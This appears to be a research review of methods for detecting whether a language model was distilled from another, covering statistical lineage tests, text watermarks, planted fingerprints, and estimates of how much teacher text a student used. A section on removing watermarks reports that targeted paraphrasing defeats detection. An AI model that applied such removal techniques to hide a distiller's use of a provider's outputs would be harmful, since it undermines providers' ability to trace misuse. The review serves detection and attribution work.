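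Indirect distillation is especially hard to rule out. Company A might train on Claude's answers and publish its model, and company B might then train on that model's answers with A's permission. B's model may carry traces of Claude even though B never used Claude. A researcher who compared B's model only with Claude could get a positive result and accuse the wrong company. Adding A's model to the comparison helps only if its writing differs enough from Claude's to tell the two apart.

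### Resemblance as a hypothesis test

A lineage test uses a suspect model's resemblance to a teacher to decide, with known error rates, whether it was distilled from that teacher. The null hypothesis is that the suspect was trained independently of the teacher. The p-value is the probability that an independently trained model would resemble the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. Calling a model distilled whenever the p-value is below 0.02 gives a false positive rate of 2%.

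A p-value of 0.02 means that a model not distilled from the teacher would have a 2% chance of matching it at least this closely, not that the suspect is 98% certain to be a student. That 2% applies to a single comparison. If a researcher checks a model against ten possible teachers at a 0.02 threshold, the model was distilled from none of them, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

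The result also depends on which models count as "independent". A student is easy to distinguish from a model that was never trained on chatbot text. A fair comparison would use models trained on the same web pages, on data from the same suppliers and perhaps on the outputs of a different teacher.

### Building the comparison group

In *Poster*, a short conference paper from Carmel High School and Purdue University in Indiana, Chen and Du (2026) created both groups themselves. They judged a suspect model by where it fell relative to small "shadow" models whose history they knew.

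1. They put 500 questions to the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and saved its reasoning. Each question also had a reference answer.
2. They made 100 copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and the other 50 on the reference answers alone, using a random half of the questions for each copy.
3. They ran each copy through the teacher's reasoning and recorded the probability it gave to every token the teacher had actually written. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the copy's score on that question.
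4. For each question, they calculated the mean and spread of the scores in both groups and modelled each group as a bell curve. A suspect's score on question i then gives a log-likelihood ratio:

   λᵢ = log [ p(score | distilled) / p(score | independent) ]

5. They added up the ratios for all 500 questions to get one number for the suspect, Λ.
6. They ranked the suspect against the independent copies:

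   p = (1 + k) / (M + 1)

   where M is the number of independent copies and k is how many of them have a Λ at least as high as the suspect's.

The fourth step corrects for difficulty, since every model predicts easy text well. Suppose that on one question the distilled copies average −0.50 and the independent copies −0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect model that scores −0.52 has λ = (0.08² − 0.02²) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1.2. A distilled model is about 3.3 times as likely as an independent one to produce that score.

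When Chen and Du judged models on single questions, they caught fewer than 10% of distilled cases at a false positive rate of 5%. They then added up the results from all 500 questions, and at a significance level of 0.02 the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.

The p-value of 0.02 is limited by the number of copies. With 50 independent copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, however obvious the resemblance. A p-value of 0.001, which might be more appropriate for a public accusation, would require about a thousand copies.

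The main weakness is the comparison group, because the independent copies learned from reference answers and never from another model's reasoning. A suspect trained on a different model's reasoning, such as DeepSeek's, might score between the two groups or among the distilled copies, but Chen and Du did not test one. They also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The test still detected these suspects at a looser level of 0.05, but their scores fell between the two groups.

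They also assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the researchers, and that the researchers know some of the questions in its training data. A provider could take these questions from its own logs once it had linked the traffic to a company. For example, Anthropic could test whether the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot were used to train Kimi K3. A positive result would support the attribution and give evidence that Moonshot had used the answers, which request counts can't give. But Anthropic would need a suitable starting model and enough computing power to fine-tune a hundred copies of it.

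### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues need no shadow models. They compare the suspect with an earlier version of the same model and measure how much better it has become at predicting each possible teacher's answers:

score = log P(answer | suspect) − log P(answer | earlier version)

with both terms averaged over the tokens. The subtraction removes the advantage of teachers whose writing any model would find easy to predict. The researchers are mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, but one works at OpenAI, which also gave money for the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

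Researchers trained 24 small students on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. Picking the one of four candidate teachers whose answers the student predicted best was correct for 2 of the 7 Llama students and none of the other 12. Comparing each student with an earlier version of itself identified the right teacher for all 19. The same comparison also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released models known to be R1's students.

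Choosing a teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains the teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates. This method was correct in 85.5% of the controlled cases but only 53.6% of cases with publicly released models, compared with 50% for guessing. After they reset the threshold using other students of R1, accuracy rose to 92.9%. When they left a teacher out of the calibration, accuracy in the controlled cases was 60.5%. A researcher therefore needs confirmed students of the same teacher before testing a suspect model, and outsiders have no confirmed students of Claude's hidden reasoning.

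A second problem is that the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven released models when the researchers withheld R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. If a teacher's reasoning is hidden, only its provider could run the test properly, and outsiders would have to trust another result they couldn't verify.

### What other tests can use

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text. The test replaces every word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and builds a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher. It then checks whether the suspect model is unusually close to one candidate, given how close the candidates are to one another.

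They tried this on twelve models that other developers had made by further training two of R1's students. Ten of the twelve had gone through RL or a similar process without any more of R1's text. The test identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, with both mathematical and conversational questions. This is the best evidence that signs of a teacher can survive later training. Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 for all twelve with mathematical questions, but for none with one set of conversational questions and for four with another.

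The text-only test produced far fewer exact matches when Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the true teacher to the candidates, a situation that indirect distillation creates. They also found that more supervised fine-tuning could make the earlier teacher impossible to identify. They warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

Model updates can also make a teacher harder to identify. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system to recognise text from five model families. It was right 99.7% of the time on familiar subjects and model versions, but 74.3% of the time when both were unfamiliar. It also correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested. But a student may well have learned from a version of Claude that the researchers never sampled, so the lower figure is a better guide to how useful the system is.

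Other researchers have examined the student model's internal workings. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, compared these routing patterns in nine pairs of small models, each containing one student of R1 and one model trained without it. They report 94% accuracy, but this is an average across four subject areas, and the method picked the right model in eight of the nine pairs. A classifier based on writing style was right in seven, one fewer.

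A second version, which trains stand-in models on the teacher's and student's text, picked the right model in all nine cases. In the same experiment, a test based on the models' claimed identities scored 0%, because the students had learned from material such as code and mathematics that contained nothing about their identities. All these results come from forced choices between two models, one of which was certain to be a student, whereas an investigator with a single suspect model doesn't know whether it is a student.

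In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) test for distillation when the original training data is unavailable. They use the student's weights to generate test inputs, then compare the student's outputs with those of each possible teacher. They report large improvements over earlier methods, including a 71.2% improvement on the ImageNet photo collection. But they tested image classifiers and image generators, not language models. Their classifier test also needs the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which API customers don't get.

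A narrower test checks whether a particular question was in the student's training data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, noticed that distilled models write more confidently when they answer questions they trained on. The researchers average (1 − p)^0.6 over the first 300 tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A low average suggests that the question was in the training data.

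The test's best AUC was 0.918. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training question above a random new one, so guessing would score 0.5. In that best case, the test identified only 47% of training questions at a false positive rate of 1%. On another combination of model and data, the AUC was 0.562. A positive result also doesn't identify the teacher, since a developer could have trained on the same question with an answer from another source.

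| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Token probabilities, or its preferred token at each position; a starting model to copy | Reasoning on questions from the suspect's training data |
| Earlier version (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the suspect and a comparable earlier version | Answers with full reasoning |
| Grammatical profile (Jang and colleagues) | Text | Text from every candidate |
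| Expert routing (Li and colleagues) | Internal routing, or text for training a stand-in | Text for training a stand-in |
| Image models (Shi and colleagues) | Weights | Outputs through an API |
| Individual questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Token probabilities for its own answers | Nothing, but the tester needs a list of questions |

None of these tests requires the provider to have planted a signal in its output, so researchers can use them on models that already exist.

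### From the laboratory to accused models

The clearest results come from conditions that suit the tests. Chen and Du's suspect models have 3 billion parameters, and the students that Rawat and colleagues trained have between 1.5 and 4 billion. DeepSeek-R1 has 685 billion. The laboratory students usually had one teacher and learned from about a thousand of its answers in the last stage of training. The accused companies allegedly used several American models, mixed or rewrote the results, and then did extensive reinforcement learning. Rawat and colleagues say they do not know which teacher their method would identify if one model wrote an answer and another rewrote it. Except in the paraphrasing experiments, the students' developers weren't trying to avoid detection. The tests could also miss a teacher that was used to clean data or grade answers, because the student then learns from little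 of the teacher's text.

Researchers have tested a few of the accused commercial models. The identity and similarity scores for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus are the weakest evidence. Rawat and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, the model at the centre of OpenAI's original complaint, and their method ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the possible teachers.

They also looked for frequent use of unusual characters, a habit peculiar to OpenAI's o1 and o3. They measured how much worse a model predicted o1's answers after they replaced these characters with plain codes, again relative to an earlier version of the model. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had deliberately trained on o1's answers. R1's gap is more than ten times that of a known student, which suggests that something besides distillation is contributing. The earlier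 version was a much smaller DeepSeek model, so the gap probably also reflects many other changes DeepSeek made in between. The gap depends heavily on the comparison model. For OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.83 against the old GPT-2 XL and 0.32 against the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

The main test also gave an odd result for the gpt-oss models, ranking DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest. Taken literally, this would suggest that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. More likely, all of these models share some influence from o1, which the method would tend to underrate because OpenAI hides its reasoning. The researchers had no suitable earlier version for gpt-oss either. Indirect links like these could also make a Chinese company appear to have distilled OpenAI's models when it had not.

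The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B is easier to interpret. R1 ranked first on both sets of questions by a clear margin, and it was released between QwQ's preview and final versions. This suggests that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's answers, but R1 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the result isn't evidence of adversarial distillation from an American provider.

Rawat and colleagues call all three results preliminary and insufficient for definitive conclusions. Ko and colleagues have also applied their system to deployed models with no disclosed teacher, so those results can't be checked against a known answer. So far, no lineage test has settled an accusation against a commercial model.

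### Why a positive result is not a quantity

A positive result is evidence that the teacher influenced the student, but it doesn't measure how much of the student's training data came from the teacher. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, so a positive result is possible with very little data. However, those 32 answers were all the student's new training up to that point, so the experiment doesn't show that 32 answers among millions would be detectable.

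A tiny p-value doesn't mean the student trained on a large number of the teacher's answers. In the controlled experiments, some students that had trained on about 1,000 answers had p-values around 10⁻¹²¹. P-values shrink as researchers ask more questions, even when the student stays the same.

The size of the score is not a much better measure, because it depends heavily on the teacher. Rawat and colleagues tested students that had trained on similar numbers of answers. Under their full detection rule, all the students of two reasoning models produced clear positives, but only one of seven Llama students did. A weak score could therefore mean that a model trained on a few answers from one teacher or many from another. Training repeatedly on the same answers can also raise the score. When Lee and colleagues trained a model three times on the same set of answers, its similarity score on one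 set of questions rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third, although the teacher had supplied no new material.

To estimate how much of a suspect model's training data came from the teacher, researchers would need to train students with known shares of the teacher's text, perhaps 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The rest of the data, the starting model and the later training would have to resemble the suspect's. They would also need to repeat each run several times to see how much the score varies by chance. If students with 5% averaged 0.30, students with 20% averaged 0.32 and individual runs varied by 0.03, a suspect scoring 0.31 could belong to either group. Even a good calibration curve would miss any teacher text that had no detectable effect on the finished model.

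A provider might learn more by testing whether the suspect model was trained on individual questions from the provider's logs. Suppose the provider attributes 10 million exchanges to a company and tests a random sample, and the test flags 10% of the questions as training data. The formula for correcting traffic counts also works here. At Zhang and colleagues' best error rates, the test catches 47% of training questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The estimated share is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.47 − 0.01), or about 20%, which means the company trained on roughly 2 million of the exchanges. But if the test catches only 20% of training questions on this model, the estimate rises to 47%, or 4.7 million. The provider would therefore need to measure the error rates on models very similar to the suspect model. To convert either estimate into a share of the training data, it would also need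 the size of the model's whole training set, which only the developer knows.

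## Watermarks and planted fingerprints

A test that relies on a teacher's natural habits needs a comparison group, because two models can write alike without either having learned from the other. A provider can largely avoid this problem by planting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's output that it can detect later with a secret key. Because the key is random, a model that has never learned from marked text should match the pattern only by chance, even if the rest of its training was similar. But the provider has to plant the watermark before the distillation takes place.

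Researchers also plant "fingerprints" designed specifically to show up in a student model. The behavioural fingerprints that providers use to link accounts in their traffic are unrelated. They describe how customers act and leave no mark in a student model.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one, and the watermark adjusts those scores.

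1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator marks a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as "green".
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
4. After each new token, the software draws a fresh green list.

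Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, even without access to the model. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), gives the test statistic:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of all tokens and γ is the green share expected by chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 10,000 tokens should contain about 5,000 green ones. If it contains 5,200, z = 200/50 = 4, and chance alone produces a value that high about 3 times in 100,000. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same 52% means 520 green tokens and a z of about 1.3, which chance produces about one time in ten. A faint watermark is therefore detectable only in a long text.

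A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but also pushes the model towards words it would normally avoid. SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, changes only the random draw, not the model's probabilities. It draws many candidate tokens in the ordinary way, then runs a knockout tournament between them in which the winners depend on the key (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*). The detector checks whether the tokens in a text would have done unusually well in their tournaments.

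Both methods work only where the model can choose between several acceptable outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives an example where it can't: in a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, only one word can correctly follow "Principia". For the same reason, Anthropic says, code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. This makes the watermark less useful for detecting distillation, because records of coding sessions are among the material distillers value most.

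### How a student inherits the mark

In supervised fine-tuning, a student learns to predict the teacher's next token. If the key favours "grey" over "overcast" after a certain phrase, the teacher's text will contain "grey" there more often, and the student will learn that preference. The student learns only the preferences that appear often enough in its training text, not the key itself, so its choices after an unfamiliar phrase are unrelated to the green list.

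The watermark a student model inherits is much fainter than the teacher's. In one example from *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the z-score fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the student's. If the two texts were equally long, the student kept less than a third of the teacher's excess of green tokens, the ones the watermark favors.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of this effect in language models. The researchers, mostly at Meta, had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions and answers, totalling about 14 million tokens. They then trained an older model, Llama-1-7B, on six versions of this data set, in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the text carried a green-list watermark. The rest was unwatermarked text from the same teacher.

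An ordinary watermark detector worked poorly on the student's answers because most of the text had nothing to do with the marked training examples. The researchers did better by scoring hundreds of thousands of tokens and counting only those that followed phrases common in the teacher's marked text. When they had the student's weights, they ran the teacher's text through it and recorded the token it would have chosen at each point. The table gives the smallest share of marked training examples they could detect with a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

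| Access to the student | Provider holds the marked text used in training | Provider holds only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Text answers only | 1% | 10% |

The smallest marked share the researchers tried was 1%, so the true limit in the first column could be lower. When they had the training text, the p-values at 1% were below 10⁻³⁰ with the weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ without them. Anthropic could often have both the text and the weights, since it says it has linked large numbers of exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose weights are often public. It wouldn't need to know exactly which exchanges a company had used, because with a marked share of 5% and access to the weights, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ even when the student had trained on only 0.1% of the text in the researchers' collection.

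A watermark test can falsely implicate a clean model, meaning one that has never trained on watermarked text. If its prompt contains watermarked text, the model may repeat phrases from it, and those phrases carry the watermark. When Sander and colleagues didn't remove these repetitions, a clean model tested through its answers got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. A careless provider could therefore accuse an innocent company on seemingly overwhelming evidence. After the researchers removed the repetitions, the average p-value for clean models was close to 0.5, as it should be.

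The experiment also covered only one stage of training on a fairly small data set. One per cent of 14 million tokens is 140,000, while Epoch AI estimated that R1's SFT data came to 6.4 billion tokens. The teacher's size, however, seems to matter little. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same line of work, reports almost identical p-values for teachers with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

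### Longer windows and stronger tests

How much of a watermark a student inherits depends heavily on the window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. A one-token window produces the same list every time a common word such as "the" appears, so the student has many chances to learn it. Most three-token sequences are rare, so the student has few chances to learn their lists. Pan and colleagues found no SynthID-Text watermark in a student's output when the window was two tokens, even in samples of a million tokens. The green-list watermark disappeared at three. Anthropic says only that Claude's watermark depends on "a few words that come before", so outsiders can't tell how well a student would learn it.

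More recent work has partly overcome this limit. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained students on mathematical reasoning marked with three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, all with three-token windows. All three were clearly detectable in the students. However, the Meta team had the students' weights and exact training text, while Pan and colleagues looked only at what the students wrote.

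In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, also at Meta, report the strongest results from a student's answers alone. They examine how training on those answers would change another model.

1. The teacher answers a set of questions under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each key, the researchers calculate the direction in which training on those answers would push the weights of a small, clean model.
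3. They do the same with the suspect's answers to other questions, and remove the directions that answers from ordinary models have in common.
4. They rank the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the real key comes first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

They tried this on 1,200 students with 24 different designs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark had a one-token window and 45% when it had a three-token window. The earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. In a separate comparison using SynthID-Text with a three-token window, the new test detected 78% of students.

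All of these students had trained entirely on marked answers in mathematics. The investigator also has to guess which capability the distiller wanted to copy. For 100 students distilled on one collection of mathematics problems, the test caught 83% at a false positive rate of 1% when it used other problems from that collection. It caught 10% with simpler mathematics problems, 4% with programming questions and 1% with ordinary conversation, which is no better than chance. Failing to find a watermark in a model's conversation is therefore almost no evidence about whether its developer distilled mathematics.

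### Fingerprints built for students

Watermarks are usually designed to identify AI-written text, and any trace they leave in a student model is a by-product. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal designed for students to learn. As the teacher generates text, the method uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which green tokens would most increase the student's later tendency to produce green tokens. It then favours those tokens instead of giving every green token the same bonus.

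At the same level of teacher accuracy on school mathematics, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. That is an improvement, but 0.01 would still be weak support for a public accusation. Stronger fingerprints reduce the quality of the teacher's answers more. At the settings the researchers used to test partly marked training data, the teacher solved 52% of the problems, compared with 47% for an ordinary green-list watermark chosen to have a similar effect on quality. The researchers expect providers to mark only the answers to requests they already suspect. If so, honest customers whom a classifier wrongly flags would get the worse answers.

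Another approach is to plant a fact instead of a statistical preference. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, inserted arbitrary associations into a teacher's reasoning, such as a meaningless equation, and then asked the suspected student model about them. In additional tests with two phrases that had more meaning, five questions were enough to identify the student in all but one combination of student and phrase. Asking five questions would take far less work than scoring a million tokens, but a planted phrase is easier to notice in the training data than a slight preference among ordinary words. *Asking Back* (2026) plants a habit in how the teacher interacts with users and measures how often a student shows it. Such a habit could be harder to find with a text search.

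*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers the use of a model as a grader, which most other tests miss, by putting the mark in the scores. A student model rewarded with those scores developed detectable preferences for certain answer layouts and problem-solving strategies. The mark was still detectable after continued training, though deliberate removal weakened it further. If this worked with a commercial model, the provider could find evidence that another company had used the model as a grader, which request counts can suggest but not confirm.

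The mark can also pass to a student with a very different design. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a method for protecting mixture-of-experts models if their weights are stolen. After a student that was not a mixture of experts was trained on 40,000 passages from a marked model, the test flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students trained on an unmarked version's output.

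### Removing the signal

Pan and colleagues tested whether a distiller could remove the watermark from a student while keeping what it had learned. Half of them were at Tsinghua University, one worked for Zhipu, and the lead author did the work as an intern at Zhipu. They trained the student, Llama-7B, on 200,000 questions and answers from a Zhipu model. To remove the watermark, they tried paraphrasing the training data, paraphrasing it specifically to counter the watermark, and adjusting the trained student's word choices. The table shows the p-values from 30,000 tokens of the student's writing, for watermarks with a one-token window.

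| Treatment | Green-list watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Adjusting the student's output | 0.012 | 0.044 |

Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the student's score on a test of conversational ability by 15% to 32%, and targeted paraphrasing lowered it by 26% to 51%. Adjusting the output lowered it by less than 5%. But the paraphrasing model was much weaker than today's models, so a distiller would probably lose less quality now.

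Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that adjusting the output does not always remove the watermark completely, although they say it does so thoroughly. For the green-list watermark in the table, the p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.012 at 30,000, as it would if a small excess of green tokens remained. If that trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z of about 7. With a two-token window, they found no such excess even in a million tokens.

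A developer may also weaken the mark unintentionally by fine-tuning the student on other data. In 2024, Sander and colleagues trained a student on 10% marked text, then fine-tuned it again on human writing. The average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, later fine-tuning on clean reasoning data defeated the test based on students' answers, even for watermarks with a one-token window. The test caught 3% of students at a false positive rate of 5%. A test using the students' weights and original training text still caught 92%, so the mark had survived in the models but was no longer detectable in their answers.

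### From a signal to a share

In principle, a watermark could show how much of a student's training text came from the teacher. The measure would have to be the student's excess of green tokens rather than z, because z also grows with the amount of text scored. If a student picks green tokens 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%, z is 2 after 10,000 tokens and 20 after a million.

As with a lineage test, investigators could convert the excess into a share of training text only by training students on known shares. If the green rate rose in a straight line from 50% in students trained on no marked text to 54% in students trained only on marked text, a suspect at 51% would have got about a quarter of its training text from the teacher. With a million scored tokens, random variation would make that estimated share uncertain by only about 2.5 percentage points either way.

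Most of the uncertainty would come from the calibration. Sander and colleagues trained students on the same fully marked data with different methods, and the p-values ranged from 10⁻¹¹ with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning to 10⁻⁵⁸ with a high learning rate, the setting that controls how far each example changes the model. A rough conversion from these p-values gives the second student about 2.4 times the first one's excess of green tokens. An investigator who calibrated with one method could misjudge the marked share of the training data by that factor if the suspect's developer had used the other.

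The calibration students would therefore have to resemble the suspect closely. Investigators would also have to train several students at each share, using different keys, since a starting model may happen to favour some green lists over others. Chang and colleagues trained 50 students for each share they tested, which is feasible for models with 3 billion parameters but far too expensive for a model the size of R1.

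They also found that detection did not rise in proportion to the share of watermarked training text. With a three-token window, their test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the text was watermarked, but it detected more than 90% of student models when the share reached 75%. A negative result is therefore compatible with no distillation or with distilled text making up as much as a tenth of the training data, which in a large data set could be hundreds of millions of tokens.

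Several ordinary practices would blur the estimate further:

- **Mixing teachers.** Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a teacher with a green-list watermark and another with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the first rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹ and for the second from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Halving each teacher's share explains some of this, but two watermarks can also pull the student towards different words. In an extreme case, in which one teacher's green list was exactly the other's red list, the marks cancelled out.
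- **Paraphrasing.** A rewritten answer may teach the student the same mathematics with little of the original wording. The watermark would then understate how much of the training material came from the teacher.
- **Filtering.** In the TextSeal experiment, the teacher wrote 5,000 solutions with SynthID-Text, and 2,408 survived the quality checks. A provider would have counted all 5,000, while a watermark could measure only the effect of the ones that reached the student.
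- **Reinforcement learning.** Chang and colleagues caught every student at a false positive rate of 5% after further RL. But RL makes the share itself harder to define, because the student then learns mostly from its own attempts, which may repeat preferences it inherited from the teacher.

Even a well-calibrated share would apply only to the subjects that investigators had tested, but it could include material that no traffic count covers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported models carry the watermark when customers reach them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic. The share would also include marked transcripts that a company bought from data vendors, as SenseTime allegedly did, and Claude's answers that a developer had innocently collected from the web. The watermark alone could not distinguish the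 purchased transcripts from the innocently collected answers.

### Which providers mark their text

Anthropic and Google are the two large providers known to watermark text. Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots since 2024, but that doesn't show whether it also watermarks text from its API. Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method, and has since extended the watermark to many older models. In some of these, including Opus 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes certain settings.

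It is less clear whether OpenAI watermarks its text. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google have adopted SynthID for images, which is not evidence about text. Anthropic says that other major developers have signed the same European code of practice and will introduce their own watermarks, but it doesn't name them.

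No public accusation of distillation appears to rest on a watermark. Anthropic's published accusations rely on analysis of its traffic. OpenAI and the US agencies have disclosed less about their evidence, so they could have used a watermark without saying so. Xu and colleagues wrote in February that companies making these claims "lack statistically grounded methods" to support them.

The dates also rule out the announced Claude watermark as evidence for the published counts. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi took place between March and July, before the watermark began. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so the original version of that model cannot contain the watermark. Anthropic could test models that companies have trained on Claude's answers since the watermark began, but it has not published a result.

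### Why providers disclose so little

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act and had to disclose it. A provider that planted a fingerprint only to catch distillers would have no such duty and would have several reasons to keep it secret.

Customers may object to any change in the output. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Anthropic replies that its own tests showed no effect on quality, and cites Google's comparison of user ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers, which found no significant difference. The TextSeal study likewise found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons by human judges. This is fairly good evidence that watermarks preserve quality when they change only the random draw. It doesn't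 cover fingerprints like Xu and colleagues', which deliberately change the probabilities. A provider that used one might have to explain to paying customers why some of them had received worse answers.

Providers also need to keep the key secret, because anyone who had it could remove the watermark precisely or forge it in text Claude never wrote. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic has opened its detector to selected organisations, including regulators and independent researchers, but offers it for checking passages of text. Auditing a student model requires much more, such as scoring the model's predictions token by token or having Claude answer the same questions under decoy keys.

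If Anthropic announced a positive result, outsiders would have to trust its choice of key as well as its calculation. A provider that tried 1,000 keys after seeing a suspect's output could expect about one of them to give a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance. It could rule this out by publishing a hash of the key before the suspect's developer trained the model, and later giving the key to an auditor.

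A public accusation would also warn distillers that the fingerprint exists. They could then search their data for it, paraphrase more heavily or use another teacher, and the provider would lose a method that might have caught them again. The lack of published watermark evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a provider with a working fingerprint would have good reason to keep it private and use it to decide which accounts to ban.

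## Estimating the total from what was detected

A watermark might one day show how much of a Chinese model's training text came from Claude. For now, anyone who wants a total has to start with the exchanges a provider detected and work outwards:

teacher text used in training = (exchanges detected / share detected) × tokens per exchange × share kept

That calculation covers one provider. Estimating the total would mean repeating it for every provider and adding any transcripts that developers bought. Providers have published figures only for the exchanges they detected.

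| Step | Status | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges detected | Measured by the provider, unchecked | 151 million for Alibaba, the largest count |
| Tokens per exchange | Assumed | Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 |
| Share kept for training | Unknown | A few details about Zhipu and Moonshot |
| Undetected use at the same provider | Unknown | Nothing |
| Use at other providers | Mostly unknown | Two small counts, from Google and OpenAI |
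| Bought transcripts | Unknown | One named buyer, SenseTime, and no amounts |

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert converted the February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax into tokens in his article for Interconnects. Together the two companies had made 16.4 million exchanges, and he supposed that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

- 16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion
- 16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion

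He rounded this to 150 to 400 billion. He assumed the length without giving a source, introduced it with an "if", and said that estimates would vary.

It is also unclear from his wording whether he is counting only the tokens in Claude's response or those in the whole exchange, including the request. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the routing service OpenRouter, reports that the average request had grown to over 6,000 tokens and the average response to about 400. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. So 10,000 to 25,000 tokens is a reasonable guess for a whole programming exchange, and MiniMax mainly targeted programming and tool use. If the figure covers only the response, it is at least 25 times the average.

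At OpenRouter's average response length, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain 6.6 billion tokens of Claude's output. This estimate is probably too low, because the average includes many short answers to ordinary customers, while distillers often wanted long reasoning.

Counting requests also inflates the total in another way, because AI agents send the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent starts a programming task with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, then takes 50 steps. At each step Claude writes 400 tokens, the agent's tools return another 100, and the agent sends the whole history back with its next request. The average request is 17,250 tokens long, and Claude processes about 880,000 tokens over the task. But the finished transcript has only 30,000 tokens, of which Claude wrote 20,000. Under Lambert's assumption, the task would total 500,000 to 1.25 million tokens. That range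 includes the number of tokens processed, but it is at least 16 times the amount of text available for training.

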